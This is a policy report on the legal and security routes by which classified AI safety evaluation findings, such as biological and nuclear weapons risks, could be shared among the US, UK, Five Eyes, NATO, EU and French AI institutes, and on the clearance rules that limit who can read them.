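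Officials have a lot of discretion over whether to share even nuclear findings with Britain. Both governments have to agree that the information is necessary, and the United States applies its own internal procedures before sending it. An American official who doubts that Britain needs a report can withhold it without breaking the agreement. The year's notice protects Britain from a sudden end to the arrangement but does not guarantee it any particular report.

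The President could also involve CAISI more directly, because section 144 lets him authorise any US agency to pass on Restricted Data within the terms of an existing agreement. He could therefore let CAISI share nuclear findings with Britain without a new law, but for Japan he would first need an agreement that covered such findings.

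## Do Five Eyes channels reach the AI institutes?

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their intelligence agencies routinely exchange secrets over secure systems, which could carry a classified finding about an AI model to a close ally. However, the AI institutes belong to science, industry and commerce ministries, so a finding can reach an allied government without reaching the people there who test AI models.

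### What the UKUSA agreement covers

The Five Eyes partnership began with an agreement on signals intelligence, which agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Britain and the United States signed what is now called the UKUSA agreement in March 1946 and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

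The current text of the Five Eyes agreement is secret. Privacy International, a campaign group, sued several US agencies for records but had not seen the current text when it wrote *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). The best public guide is the NSA's declassified file *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), which includes a revision that the American and British signals agencies had informally agreed to by October 1956. The rules may have changed a lot since then.

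The 1956 text covers only communications intelligence, meaning what an agency learns by intercepting and studying foreign communications. Each side gives the other raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". Either side can exclude work from the exchange only if the other agrees. It can withhold a method on its own authority, but must tell the other side and describe what it is withholding.

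Under the 1956 terms for sharing signals intelligence, Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, could expect to receive American intercepts without asking. If the NSA withheld a method, GCHQ would at least learn that the method existed. Allies have no publicly known arrangement like this for AI findings, so UK AISI may never find out that an American test took place.

Testing an AI model does not produce communications intelligence, because nobody intercepts a foreign communication when the Department of Homeland Security puts biology questions to an American company's model. If the NSA intercepted messages in which a group abroad described how a chatbot had helped it, those messages would count as communications intelligence, and GCHQ would normally receive them. Britain might then learn which model the group was using but not how it had done in American tests. The 1956 text also lets the agencies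 exchange other material that helps them with interception, but a biology test score would rarely do that.

Permission to share an AI finding therefore has to come from elsewhere. For nuclear weapons data, it comes from the Mutual Defence Agreement with Britain. For most other classified findings, the likely basis is the 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States, which the State Department released to Privacy International. Under it, the receiving government makes the usual promises to protect secrets and not to pass them to a third government without the sender's approval. It also promises to respect private rights such as trade secrets, which matters if a report describes a company's unreleased model. British parliamentary records refer to amendments in 1983 and 1984, so the current wording may differ.

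The 1961 agreement also requires the receiving government to use a secret only for the purpose the sender gave. If an American agency sends a finding to help British police assess a terrorist plot, UK AISI cannot reuse it to design new tests unless the agency agrees.

### Who belongs, and where the institutes sit

The same five countries have two later groupings, one of cyber security agency heads, who issue joint advice, and one of interior and security ministers, who meet as the Five Country Ministerial. The AI institutes do not formally belong to either.

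The table shows each country's signals intelligence agency beside its AI institute. The list of intelligence agencies comes from a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026).

| Country | Signals intelligence agency | AI institute | Institute's parent ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | CAISI | Commerce |
| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | UK AISI | Science, Innovation and Technology |
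| Canada | Communications Security Establishment | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry, Science and Resources |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau | None publicly known | None |

Like the foreign institutes, CAISI is outside the Five Eyes partnership. It works with the NSA through the TRAINS Taskforce, but it has no publicly known right to put a report into Five Eyes systems itself.

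The route would also leave out most of the International Network. Four of its ten members are Five Eyes countries. Even if those four shared findings freely, the institutes of France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union would receive nothing through it.

### How one finding would travel

In the earlier example, Homeland Security has marked the biological report for release to Britain and Canada. It asks the NSA to send the report to GCHQ, but still controls what happens to it.

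An official at GCHQ reads the stated purpose, which is to help Britain assess how terrorists might use AI, and decides who needs the report. Counter-terrorism officials and government biologists are obvious readers. No rule requires the official to include UK AISI, which gets a copy only if the official knows that it tests the same model and agrees that it needs the result.

If GCHQ does include UK AISI, a manager with the right clearance can read the report in an approved room. But the biologist best able to repeat the test may have no clearance, in which case the manager cannot tell her which step the model helped with. He could ask her to run a broad set of tests that includes that step without singling it out. If she found the same weakness, UK AISI would have a result from its own work, though Homeland Security might object that its classified information had guided her.

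What UK AISI can do next depends largely on Homeland Security. The table applies the 1961 terms to this report.

| What UK AISI wants to do | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Discuss the report with another cleared British official who needs it | Normally nobody's in Washington, if the purpose is the same and the markings allow it |
| Use it for research unrelated to terrorism | Homeland Security's, because the purpose has changed |
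| Discuss it with the Canadian institute | Homeland Security has already consented by marking it for Canada, but the Canadian readers need clearances |
| Discuss it with the Australian institute | Homeland Security's, because the marking leaves out Australia |
| Warn the model's developer | Probably Homeland Security's, and the developer needs cleared staff to hear the details |
| Brief a parliamentary oversight body | Possibly Homeland Security's |

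There is dispute over whether limits on sharing intelligence apply to oversight bodies. The 1961 agreement mentions only a third government, but Privacy International says governments have also read such rules as barring disclosure to the bodies that oversee their intelligence agencies. It considers foreign partners unlikely to consent to such disclosure. If Britain read the agreement this way, a parliamentary committee might be unable to check whether ministers had acted on an American warning about a model.

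Signals intelligence can move more freely among the five countries. The 1956 text does not treat Canada, Australia or New Zealand as third parties, and it lets either the United States or Britain approve Canadian recipients. Under the 1961 agreement, however, Canada is a third government like any other. An intercept about a group seeking a pathogen might therefore reach Canada more easily than a test result showing that a chatbot could help the group.

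The 1956 text is stricter about companies. Each side must notify the other and get its consent before giving information from intercepts to anyone who would exploit it commercially. This rule might cover an AI developer that used the information to fix its product. If British officials learned from an American intercept that terrorists had got round a model's safeguards, they would probably have to ask Washington before telling the developer.

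Despite these complications, GCHQ has good reasons to involve UK AISI, since GCHQ may know who is trying to misuse a model and the institute knows how to test one. The heads of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 have reportedly warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That warning was about attacks on infrastructure and theft of confidential information, however, and it is unclear whether GCHQ has ever passed an American weapons finding to UK AISI.

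### What the governments have promised to share

Governments rarely announce classified exchanges, so their public documents are better evidence of their intentions than of their actions. Four documents since 2024 bear on whether the institutes are getting closer to Five Eyes channels, but none mentions nuclear or biological test results.

The American and British institutes began with a direct partnership outside the Five Eyes. In April 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The two countries also committed to sharing "vital information about the capabilities and risks"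 of AI models, as well as technical research.

That wording is broad enough to include weapons risks, and Raimondo said the work would cover risks to national security. But the announcement does not mention classified information, and a memorandum between two civilian ministries cannot override the Atomic Energy Act or an originator's control of its secrets. The memorandum gave the institutes a reason to talk regularly, and under it they could share a good deal of unclassified work.

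On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. Their advice included installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and preparing for breaches. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) calls the way the agencies share information about cyber threats "critical to our collective security", but it promises no new sharing. CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for their warning.

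The statement is weak evidence that the channels carry AI test results, because the agencies could have written it from public information. It does show that all five governments can agree on a judgement about frontier models and publish it, and they could do the same for biological risk.

The ministers went somewhat further when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to working more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" to support secure innovation and cyber security. They also shared lessons from national exercises in which officials talked through an AI emergency, and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny.

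That discussion could matter a great deal for testing, because if the five governments agreed on the characteristics, their testers could look for the same abilities and compare results. But the ministers reported only that they had discussed the subject. They promised timely access but set no deadline and did not say who should get it. They mentioned terrorists using AI to plan attacks, but not weapons of mass destruction.

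The clearest link between the institutes and the Five Eyes came on 13 October. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024 and recommitted their two institutes to working together. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards:** the two countries will collaborate on AI security standards that work together.
- **Information:** they will improve how they share it, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".
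- **Technical work:** they will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The phrase about Five Eyes channels shows that both governments expect some AI security information to be too sensitive for ordinary contact between the institutes, but it does not show that institute staff can use those channels. "Sensitive reporting" could equally mean evaluation results or intelligence reports that stay with GCHQ and its Canadian counterpart.

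The United States is not a party to the partnership, so Britain still needs American consent to send Canada an American secret. But if UK AISI tested a model itself and used no American secrets, Britain could classify the result and send it to Canada without American consent, though UK AISI would still have to respect its agreement with the developer. Receiving such results may well be the partnership's most useful effect for Canada, at least for biological risk, but it depends on UK AISI having models to test.

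### Washington's request to withhold models

In June 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. The company revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called a rare Commerce Department directive. Leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could let selected countries or companies use such models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

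Britain's access to models became an issue again in September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asked in Parliament about Anthropic withholding its latest model from UK AISI. Anthropic had announced that the model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test those models either.

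Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and one other person, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so the evidence for the request is fairly strong.

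The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's record of testing models before release, unless American testers had gone first in those cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise of "timely access" that the ministers had made in Sydney a month earlier.

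Even a policy of letting the US test first can remove most of the value of a British test. If the US review ends the day before a model's release, UK AISI has one day to find a problem in time for the developer to fix it before release. After release, the institute can use the public version, but weapons testing still requires the developer to supply a version with reduced safeguards.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Daily Telegraph report on the 11th. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration, according to Reuters' summary of the report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Both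 accounts rely on the Telegraph. Representatives for Trump and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so UK AISI went without at least one model for longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. Even a British law might not secure access, since the US government could still press an American company to refuse.

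The dispute was about access to models, and nobody reported that Washington had also stopped sharing findings. The two are connected, though, because a government that cannot test a model has to rely on someone else's results. The official's reason for the delay could also apply to findings. If American agencies want time to fix their own systems before an ally sees a model, they may want the same time before an ally reads what it can do. But a short report reveals much less than access to the model, so officials might be more willing to share one.

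UK AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, which partly substitutes for receiving American findings. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain could therefore learn roughly what American models can do, but about half a year late, and by then anyone could download a similar model. The delay may be different for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons.

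On 30 November, Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer could include British test methods and, if developers agree, British results. But if a secret American finding has shaped UK AISI's advice, the institute may be unable to explain its reasons.

### Australia and New Zealand

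Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department. As a member of the International Network, the institute can exchange unclassified results and methods with CAISI and UK AISI. It could receive the biological report in the example only if Homeland Security added Australia to the marking. The Australian Signals Directorate would then probably decide whether the institute needed the report.

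If a nuclear finding contained Restricted Data, Australia would be in the same position as Japan, because the Atomic Energy Act does not exempt Five Eyes members.

Canada has a small historical advantage over Australia and New Zealand. Under the 1956 text, the United States needed British approval for signals intelligence arrangements with any Commonwealth country except Canada, where it only had to ask for Britain's views first. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* now calls all three countries "Second Parties". If Britain still has a say, it would be over signals intelligence, not AI findings. Canada's October agreement with Britain is a more practical advantage, since Australia does not appear to have a published agreement that mentions using Five Eyes channels for AI security.

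New Zealand does not appear to have an AI institute and is not a member of the International Network. It joined the June warning through its National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of its signals agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (National Cyber Security Centre, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026). An American finding could reach the bureau, which could brief ministers directly. But New Zealand would have no specialist body to repeat the test, so it would have to trust the American result or ask another ally to check it, with American consent.

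If New Zealand creates an institute, it could put the testers inside the bureau, where they would already have clearances and secure systems. The testers would then receive classified findings more easily than UK AISI does. But they would probably find it harder to publish their work, hire foreign researchers and cooperate with institutes outside the Five Eyes.

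## Can NATO or European Union arrangements carry these findings?

France and the European Union belong to the International Network but not to the Five Eyes. France is in NATO, whose members have promised to protect each other's secrets, and the EU has an agreement with the United States on classified information. Either arrangement could carry a biological finding. For a finding that contains Restricted Data, NATO has a narrow route designed for war planning, and the EU does not appear to have any route.

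### NATO's rules for ordinary secrets

NATO members agreed to protect classified information in the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information*, signed in Brussels in March 1997. It covers information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. If the US Department of Homeland Security sent Canada a classified report on chatbots and biological weapons outside any NATO project, the 1997 agreement would not protect it, and the two countries would have to rely on an agreement of their own.

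NATO members share four classification markings, from lowest to highest: NATO Restricted, NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. Members run registries that log sensitive documents, deliver them to approved readers and later check that no copies are missing. Each government appoints a national security authority to enforce the rules and vets its own nationals before they see anything marked NATO Confidential or above.

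A member may not disclose these secrets outside NATO without the originator's consent, so it could not pass a report submitted to NATO to the Japanese or Kenyan institute unless the report's American owner agreed. The 1997 text does not require this consent for sharing within the alliance, although the owner can restrict distribution when it submits the report. NATO has 32 members, and an agency that would trust Britain and Canada with a finding may not want to share it with all the others.

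Members may use the information only for purposes laid down in the North Atlantic Treaty and the decisions that follow from it. Those purposes would include preparing for a biological attack by a hostile state, but probably not deciding whether a company may sell a chatbot, which is closer to what a civilian AI institute advises on.

### The nuclear agreement

NATO handles nuclear information under a separate agreement known as ATOMAL, after the word added to the markings on its documents. The *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, as it is formally titled, dates from 18 June 1964, replaced a 1955 agreement and took effect in March 1965. NATO's governing council declassified its two annexes only in 1998 and 2000, according to the US State Department's status list for the agreement. Countries that join NATO later sign it too. Finland did so in 2024,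 according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

Under ATOMAL, the United States may share Restricted Data and a related category, Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. American officials must first decide that NATO or a member needs the information for defence plans, training, judging enemies' nuclear capabilities, or delivery systems. These four purposes closely match the military planning route in section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act.

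These purposes suited the alliance of 1964, when European crews trained to deliver American bombs. The technical annex lists what crews and planners would need to know, such as the number, location and yield of the weapons available to NATO, the effects of an explosion, and how to recover a weapon after an accident.

A test of a commercial chatbot does not fit this list well. The annex covers the capabilities of "potential enemy nations", which would not obviously include a terrorist group using an American company's product. The British agreement has mentioned "nuclear threat reduction capabilities" since 2024, but ATOMAL's published text has no equivalent phrase.

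American officials who wanted to share a finding could still make a case for it. The annex includes information on civil defence against nuclear attack, and ends with a catch-all for anything else that American officials judge necessary to support NATO, as long as the Atomic Energy Act and the agreement allow it. The catch-all is probably their best argument. But even then, members may use American nuclear information only for NATO's defence plans and activities, or for delivery systems. An AI institute could therefore help NATO planners understand the finding, but could not use it to design a general test for new models.

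The handling rules would also be a burden. A member may pass American nuclear information to another member only with American authorisation, and copying a Secret document normally requires American approval too. The copying rule covers extracts and translations, so a French analyst would need Washington's approval to quote even two sentences of the report in her own. Each recipient sends the United States a yearly list of the documents it received and who got them, and inspectors visit at least once every 12 months, according to the security annex printed in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag, tot samenwerking* (2020). A defence ministry that already holds such documents can add one more fairly easily, but an AI institute would have to set up the whole system for a single report.

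An institute might hesitate over two of ATOMAL's other terms. If a recipient makes an invention or discovery as a result of having the information, it must make that available to the United States free of charge for defence purposes. This could include a better method of detecting questions about nuclear weapons. The United States also gives no warranty for what it shares, so an institute that relied on a mistaken finding would bear the consequences.

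Britain and other members can also share their own nuclear information "to the extent they deem necessary", covering the same types of information as the United States and on similar terms. If Britain tested an open-weight model and marked its answers using British weapons knowledge, it could in principle offer the result to NATO. But Britain and the United States have exchanged weapons information for more than six decades, so British officials might struggle to show that the knowledge behind a particular mark was purely British. If any of it came from the United States, Britain would need American consent to share the result.

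### Who at NATO would read a finding?

No part of NATO is an obvious recipient for an AI finding. Under ATOMAL, the United States has to give NATO's Secretary General enough detail to identify each written communication, but only people whose work requires the information may read it. Those readers would probably be intelligence staff or nuclear planners if the finding concerned a hostile state, though NATO's specialists on weapons of mass destruction would have more need of a finding about terrorists.

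NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, is mainly about how allies' own forces should adopt AI. The testing it calls for is meant to show that military systems are reliable and safe. Under the strategy, allies should also protect themselves against adversaries' use of AI. That gives NATO a reason to want weapons findings, but the strategy doesn't provide the people to evaluate them. It is unclear whether any NATO body has tested a frontier model for nuclear or biological risk, or has received another government's results.

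A finding that reached NATO headquarters would still have to get to the AI institutes. The United States, Britain, Canada and France are the only NATO countries among the International Network's ten members. In Britain, Canada and France, the report would probably arrive at the defence or foreign ministry, whose officials would have to decide that the institute needed it for a NATO purpose. NATO adds little for Britain and Canada, because the Five Eyes route is simpler and involves fewer governments, so the NATO route would mainly be useful for France.

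### The EU's agreement with the United States

The United States and the European Union (2007) have an agreement on classified information that covers the Council, where national governments meet, and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and could therefore receive classified American information. But the agreement does not mention nuclear information, and it is not the kind that section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires for sharing Restricted Data.

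A written report normally goes to the Council's chief registry officer, who forwards it to the member states and the Commission. An American agency that wants to tell only the AI Office about a dangerous model could therefore end up informing 27 governments. The agreement makes an exception for information that only specific officials may see. The United States can address such information to named recipients through the Commission's own registry. American officials would almost certainly insist on this exception for a weapons finding.

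Before any exchange, security authorities on both sides must agree that the recipient can protect the information. The usual limits apply to what the information may be used for and with whom it may be shared. Staff who need access to information classified Confidential or above must have clearances, which depend on investigations by their home governments.

The Commission's own 2015 security rules also require staff to keep documents classified Confidential or above in secured areas and process them only on approved systems. It is unclear whether the AI Office has cleared evaluators or a secured area of its own. If it has neither, a few officials could get clearances and read a report elsewhere in the Commission. Repeating a secret test would be much harder, because the AI Office would need an approved computer system that could run the model.

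Sharing the finding with outside experts would also be difficult. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Unless they had employment contracts with the EU, the 2007 agreement would probably treat them as contractors, and the Commission would need written American consent before showing them the finding. Their premises would also have to meet security requirements. These conditions could delay access for the people best qualified to check the finding.

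The EU could also receive findings from other allies. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists similar agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia. If UK AISI produced a classified biological result containing no American secrets, the British government could send it to the Commission without asking Washington, provided the institute's agreement with the developer allowed it.

The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after months of talks, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. BDM attributes the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out duties for developers, and the Commission's power to evaluate models comes from Article 92. ENISA's expertise is in hacking, so its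 tests are unlikely to replace an American finding about weapons. It is also a separate agency not named in the 2007 agreement, so the AI Office could not simply give it an American report for a second opinion.

### Can a regulator act on evidence the developer cannot see?

Unlike the other institutes, the AI Office can penalise developers. The AI Act lets the Commission demand changes to a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Suppose Homeland Security tells the AI Office, in a Secret report, that an American model gives real help with a biological weapon. The AI Office wants the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, and the developer replies that its own tests found nothing.

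Under the AI Act, the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The Act also applies a rule from EU product law that requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure. Citing information from an ally without disclosing what it was would not meet that standard.

EU judges have dealt with secret evidence before, mostly in sanctions cases. In 2013, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The court accepted that security may justify keeping some evidence from the person it concerns. But it held that judges must be able to examine that evidence, and that they may look for a compromise such as a summary or give less weight to evidence the person had no chance to answer. In 2008, a lower EU court annulled a freeze on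 the funds of an Iranian opposition group, partly because France would not let the judges see the secret material behind it.

Neither case concerned AI, and a court might treat a software company differently from a person accused of supporting terrorism. But the 2008 case suggests that the Commission would probably lose if it acted on an American finding that Washington refused to let the judges see. Even if Washington let the judges see it, the developer could argue that a short summary left it unable to challenge the test's method.

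The AI Office would do better to treat the finding as a tip. It could ask the developer for its biological safety tests, run its own evaluation of the model and base any decision on the new results, which it could show to the developer. The United States would have to include regulatory work among the permitted uses of the report, and the Office would have to keep its tests broad enough not to reveal what the secret report contained.

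This approach would work reasonably well for biology, where open tests can use harmless stand-in tasks, but badly for a nuclear finding, because the AI Office would need someone with weapons knowledge to mark the answers. If the model is American, the finding's owner may be able to solve the problem faster by briefing the developer's cleared staff without involving the EU.

### France as the test case

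France has its own nuclear weapons, and its AI institute, INESIA, has unusually close ties to the state's security apparatus. According to LNE (2025), INESIA brings together four existing bodies: ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms; and LNE itself, the national testing laboratory. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

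SGDSN is therefore well placed to receive a weapons finding. Its organisation chart in the *Rapport d'activité 2024* shows units for protecting secrets and for non-proliferation, and an operator of classified government computer systems. ANSSI is also part of SGDSN. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described SGDSN's role in coordinating France's work against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An American finding could go to SGDSN, which already works on non-proliferation and helps to run the French institute, whereas in Britain it would have to pass from the intelligence or defence agencies to a science department before UK AISI saw it.

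INESIA's testers still might not be able to read the finding. Many researchers at Inria and LNE do civilian work, and SGDSN could keep it to its own non-proliferation staff and tell the institute only which subjects to test. It is unclear how many of the institute's evaluators have clearances.

The French government has been giving AI more attention. President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026, though these meetings are normally reserved for matters such as nuclear weapons and intelligence (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). But INESIA released its first publications only on 7 December, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models but trying to gain influence over AI safety.

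Neither the NATO agreement nor the EU one prevents the United States from dealing with France directly, and it would probably share a biological finding that way. Sharing a nuclear finding would be harder. France signed ATOMAL on its first day, but it does not take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy. If American officials justified sharing a finding by its value to NATO's nuclear planning, France would have a weaker claim to it than Belgium or Canada, even though neither has nuclear weapons.

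France easily meets the Atomic Energy Act's condition of "substantial progress" on its own weapons. It would also need an agreement with the United States that covers this kind of information, and it is unclear whether one exists. The table shows how different findings might reach INESIA.

| Finding | Most likely route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American biological finding | Directly from Washington to SGDSN | The owner's consent, and clearances at INESIA |
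| American nuclear finding with Restricted Data | ATOMAL or a bilateral nuclear agreement | It has to serve a purpose that the agreement allows |
| The same nuclear finding without Restricted Data | Directly from Washington to SGDSN | NNSA has to write a version that is still useful |
| British biological finding with no American secrets | Directly from London to SGDSN | Britain's agreement with the developer |
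| France's own nuclear test of an open-weight model | None needed from abroad | French weapons scientists' time, and French secrecy rules |

France depends less on American nuclear findings than any other ally outside the Five Eyes does, because its weapons scientists could judge a model's answers themselves, without Restricted Data. They could start with open-weight models. To test the most capable closed models, they would need versions with reduced safeguards on a French classified system. Getting those versions may well be harder for France than judging their answers, because American developers might hesitate to provide them without the US government's approval, especially after the White House asked two developers in September to hold back models from Britain.

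## Which partner institutes do clearance rules exclude?

Clearance rules can exclude an institute in three ways. Its country may have no agreement with the government that holds the finding. The institute may lack cleared staff, an approved room or a secure computer. Or it may have all of these, but the researcher best able to use the finding cannot get a clearance because of her nationality, past residence or foreign ties.

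An institute's own government can remove some of these obstacles by paying for a secure room and putting staff forward for vetting, but an agreement requires both governments. A researcher who arrived in the country recently may have no option but to wait.

### The ten members

The International Network still has its ten original members, according to UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The table shows how each is placed to receive an American finding. The answers for cells marked "not checked" may well be public. The United States has security-of-information agreements with dozens of countries, so several of the members with unchecked cells could have one.

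| Member | Institute's host | Security agreement with the US | Clearance system | Known link to an intelligence or defence body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Not checked | Australian Government Security Vetting Agency | Not checked |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | NATO's 1997 agreement, for NATO work only; others not checked | Not checked | Possible use of Five Eyes channels under its partnership with Britain |
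| European Union | European Commission | 2007 agreement | Staff clearances rest on checks by their home governments | Not checked |
| France | SGDSN and the economy ministry | NATO's 1997 agreement, for NATO work only; others not checked | Not checked | SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, helps to lead it |
| Japan | Not checked | Not checked | Separate vetting under a 2013 secrets law and a 2024 economic security law | Not checked |
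| Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 1961 general agreement and 1958 nuclear agreement | UK Security Vetting | Its director leads its work with national security bodies |
| United States | Department of Commerce | Not applicable | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, for company staff | Convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes the NSA |

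Even countries with well-established clearance systems can take months to clear someone. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November 2026 that clearances at the level needed for Secret material had taken 70 days over the previous 12 months, exactly its target. American companies, including AI developers, wait longer for their employees' clearances. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases.

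If an institute starts vetting a biologist only when a warning arrives, nobody there will be able to read the warning for months. It therefore has to clear people before it knows which findings it will be offered, if any.

### Vetting at UK AISI

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and some of its jobs need no vetting, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for applications to the team that studies chemical and biological risk, makes every appointment conditional on Developed Vetting (DV), the clearance for regular access to Top Secret material. The team shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, though UK AISI does not say whether any are classified.

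The level below DV is the Security Check (SC). *National security vetting*, the British government's guide to clearance levels, says SC is for regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret material. Only people with DV may see Top Secret material that carries a codeword, an extra label that restricts it to a smaller group. Some classified material from other countries also requires SC or DV, so a British researcher may need one of these clearances to read an American report even if her own work is unclassified.

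In summer 2026 UK AISI advertised for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* with a doctorate or equivalent experience, sound judgement about biosecurity risks, and enough knowledge of frontier AI to help design tests. Few people have that combination. The successful applicant also had to be based in Britain and pass both SC and DV clearance, which normally require years of residence, though UK AISI's pages give different figures for how many.

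| Where UK AISI gives the rule | Residence for SC | Residence for DV | When someone arriving in January 2027 would qualify for DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers page | 2 years or more | 10 years or more | 2037 |
| Virologist notice | 5 years | About 10 years | About 2037 |
| Open invitation to the chemical and biological team | Not given | 5 of the last 10 years | 2032 |

The official policy is more flexible than these figures suggest. Under the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), applicants need between 3 and 10 years of residence, depending on the clearance level, so that investigators have enough records to check. But a shorter stay does not automatically disqualify them, and officials should consider what they can find out about the person. Applicants may therefore have a better chance if they come from a country that readily answers British enquiries. A foreign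 virologist who reads "around 10 years" in a job notice may never apply, even though officials might have cleared her.

Nationality is a separate obstacle. UK AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* job, which involved building the computer systems the team runs its experiments on, was open only to British nationals, including dual nationals. UK AISI gave no reason, but people who maintain a computer system can often read whatever is stored on it. The virologist's job had no such restriction, so a Canadian could in principle design a test but not maintain the system it runs on. Its application form did ask whether candidates were citizens of any Five Eyes country. UK AISI did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that some foreign secrets carry markings that limit which nationalities may read them.

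DV interviewers may also ask about travel and about family and friends abroad, according to *DV*, the official guide for applicants. They can recommend a clearance with restrictions that reduce a risk or a conflict of interest. For example, a researcher with close relatives in another country might pass her vetting but not be allowed to see intelligence about that country. Staff who handle secrets owned by foreign governments, NATO or the EU face additional controls, as *United Kingdom Security Vetting existing clearance holders* notes.

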